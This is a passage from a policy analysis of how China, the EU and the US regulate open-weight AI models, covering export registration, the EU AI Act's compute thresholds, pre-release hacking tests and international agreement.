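The list is a draft, but one requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, giving the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect.

Registration doesn't seem to have delayed open releases much. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing. The commentary account belongs to China's state broadcaster and was defending the policy, but the timing of releases supports its report. DeepSeek published an updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, the day after the announcement. Less than three weeks later, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the two-trillion limit.

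Public comments closed on 15 November. The announcement gave no date for a final list, and Chinese labs have kept publishing weights since the deadline. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December, but that model is far too small to test the limit. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which should have about 3 trillion parameters, will be a better test. Alibaba decided to keep the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max closed the day after comments ended, but commercial reasons are enough to explain that decision.

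Before October, a lab could publish a large model without telling the commerce ministry. Under the draft, approval would be automatic, but the ministry would know about each release beforehand and could later make approval less automatic. Brand and Lambert acknowledge that many specialists consider the proposal important for this reason.

### The blocked sale of Manus

In April 2026 China blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. Manus was known for its agent software, which ran on other companies' models, so the main things at stake were its product, staff and expertise.

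Some specialists whom Brand and Lambert trust think the October draft is more about preventing sales like this one than about frontier models. The text gives this view some support, because the events that China's Ministry of Commerce requires a company to register include a change that puts Chinese technology under a foreign owner or controller. A lab can therefore be almost free to publish its weights while its founders need the government's approval to sell the company. This combination makes sense if Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models but wants the people who build the next ones to stay under Chinese control.

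### The European Union's duties for open models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including a Chinese lab that puts weights on a public download site. These rules took effect in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models such as DeepSeek-R1 comply.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with "systemic risk" |
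|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test for serious risks and reduce them | No such duty | Required |
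| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No such duty | Required |

The exemptions depend on the licence. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open source if it requires some commercial users to get separate permission. DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies, but Moonshot's licence for K3 very probably doesn't, so K3 would get no exemption even if it were small.

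The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training, including post-training, took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a larger one does not. Rule-of-thumb estimates put the three main models on different sides of the European and Chinese limits.

| Model | Total parameters | Pre-training operations | Above the EU limit? | Above China's draft limit? |
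|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | about 4 × 10²⁴ | Not from pre-training alone | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Very probably | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Almost certainly | Yes |

V4-Pro would cross the EU limit if post-training added 3% to its computation. For comparison, R1's reasoning training alone took 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training. The K3 figure assumes V4-Pro's token count, but K3 would cross the limit with 16 trillion tokens, about as many as K2 had.

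The table also shows the weakness of counting operations or parameters. V4.1-Flash outscored V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own tests, but it is the model most likely to fall below both limits. A lab that trains more efficiently can build a more capable and possibly more dangerous model without reaching the limits that trigger extra duties.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw models from the market. A fine matters more to a lab that wants European customers than to one that publishes model weights, has no office in the EU and earns little there. No Chinese lab was among the original signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which is meant to help developers comply.

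### What a rule can do once copies exist

A government can still control much of the official use of a model after people have downloaded it. DHS can make an agency delete DeepSeek, and a regulator could require a hospital to test any model it uses in patient care. Large cloud companies would also obey an order to stop hosting a model. Such an order would limit the use of K3 much more than the use of a model small enough to run on a personal computer.

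None of these measures would stop a criminal who already has a copy of a model. Withdrawing the model from the EU market or putting its developer on the Entity List doesn't affect that copy, though listing can make the developer's next model slower or more expensive to build. A government has to act before a dangerous model is published to keep it away from criminals.

A government could require labs to have their strongest models tested without filters before publishing the weights, and could delay publication if the results were bad. British and American testers published their report on K3's hacking ability four days before the weights came out, which shows that such testing can be done in time, but they had no power to delay the release. Only Beijing can delay a Chinese lab's release, and it could ask for test results as part of its registration system.

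A short initial test of hacking and biology skills would be a better way to choose which models need full testing than counting operations, which could miss V4.1-Flash. Testers would first have to remove the model's refusals, as an attacker would. The main objection to a testing rule is that officials could use it to protect favoured companies or suppress models for political reasons. This is a serious concern in China, where labs must already follow censorship rules.

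**International agreement.** One country's restraint achieves little if a lab elsewhere publishes a similar model. Suppose five labs can each build a dangerous model and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If one lab agrees never to publish, the chance falls only to 59%. All five have to agree before it reaches zero.

An agreement between the United States and China on publishing weights would be easier to check than one on training, because anyone can download and test a published model, while a lab can train in secret. The two governments also share some concerns. AI-written malware is among the technologies that China wants to ban from export, and its commerce ministry called for countries to deal jointly with the spread of AI and the loss of control over it. The obstacles are political. The United States accuses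 Chinese labs of copying its models and restricts their access to chips, and an agreement would require China to give up releases that win it influence abroad. A narrow agreement on hacking tests would be more realistic than a general limit on open models.

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Supporters of leaving weights unrestricted say that open models benefit research, privacy and competition, and that defenders use them too. They also argue that if the United States restricted its own labs, developers would have little choice but to build on Chinese models. US restrictions could also be challenged under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, but weights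 differ enough from code that a court might not extend the protection to them.

The case against restricting open models was stronger in 2024, when they were poor at hacking. Zhipu's results for GLM-5.3 suggest that this is no longer true. There is still little public evidence that open weights have caused serious harm, which counts against broad restrictions. But if a government waits for such evidence, the harm may come from a model that is already public, and a new rule could then apply only to later models.
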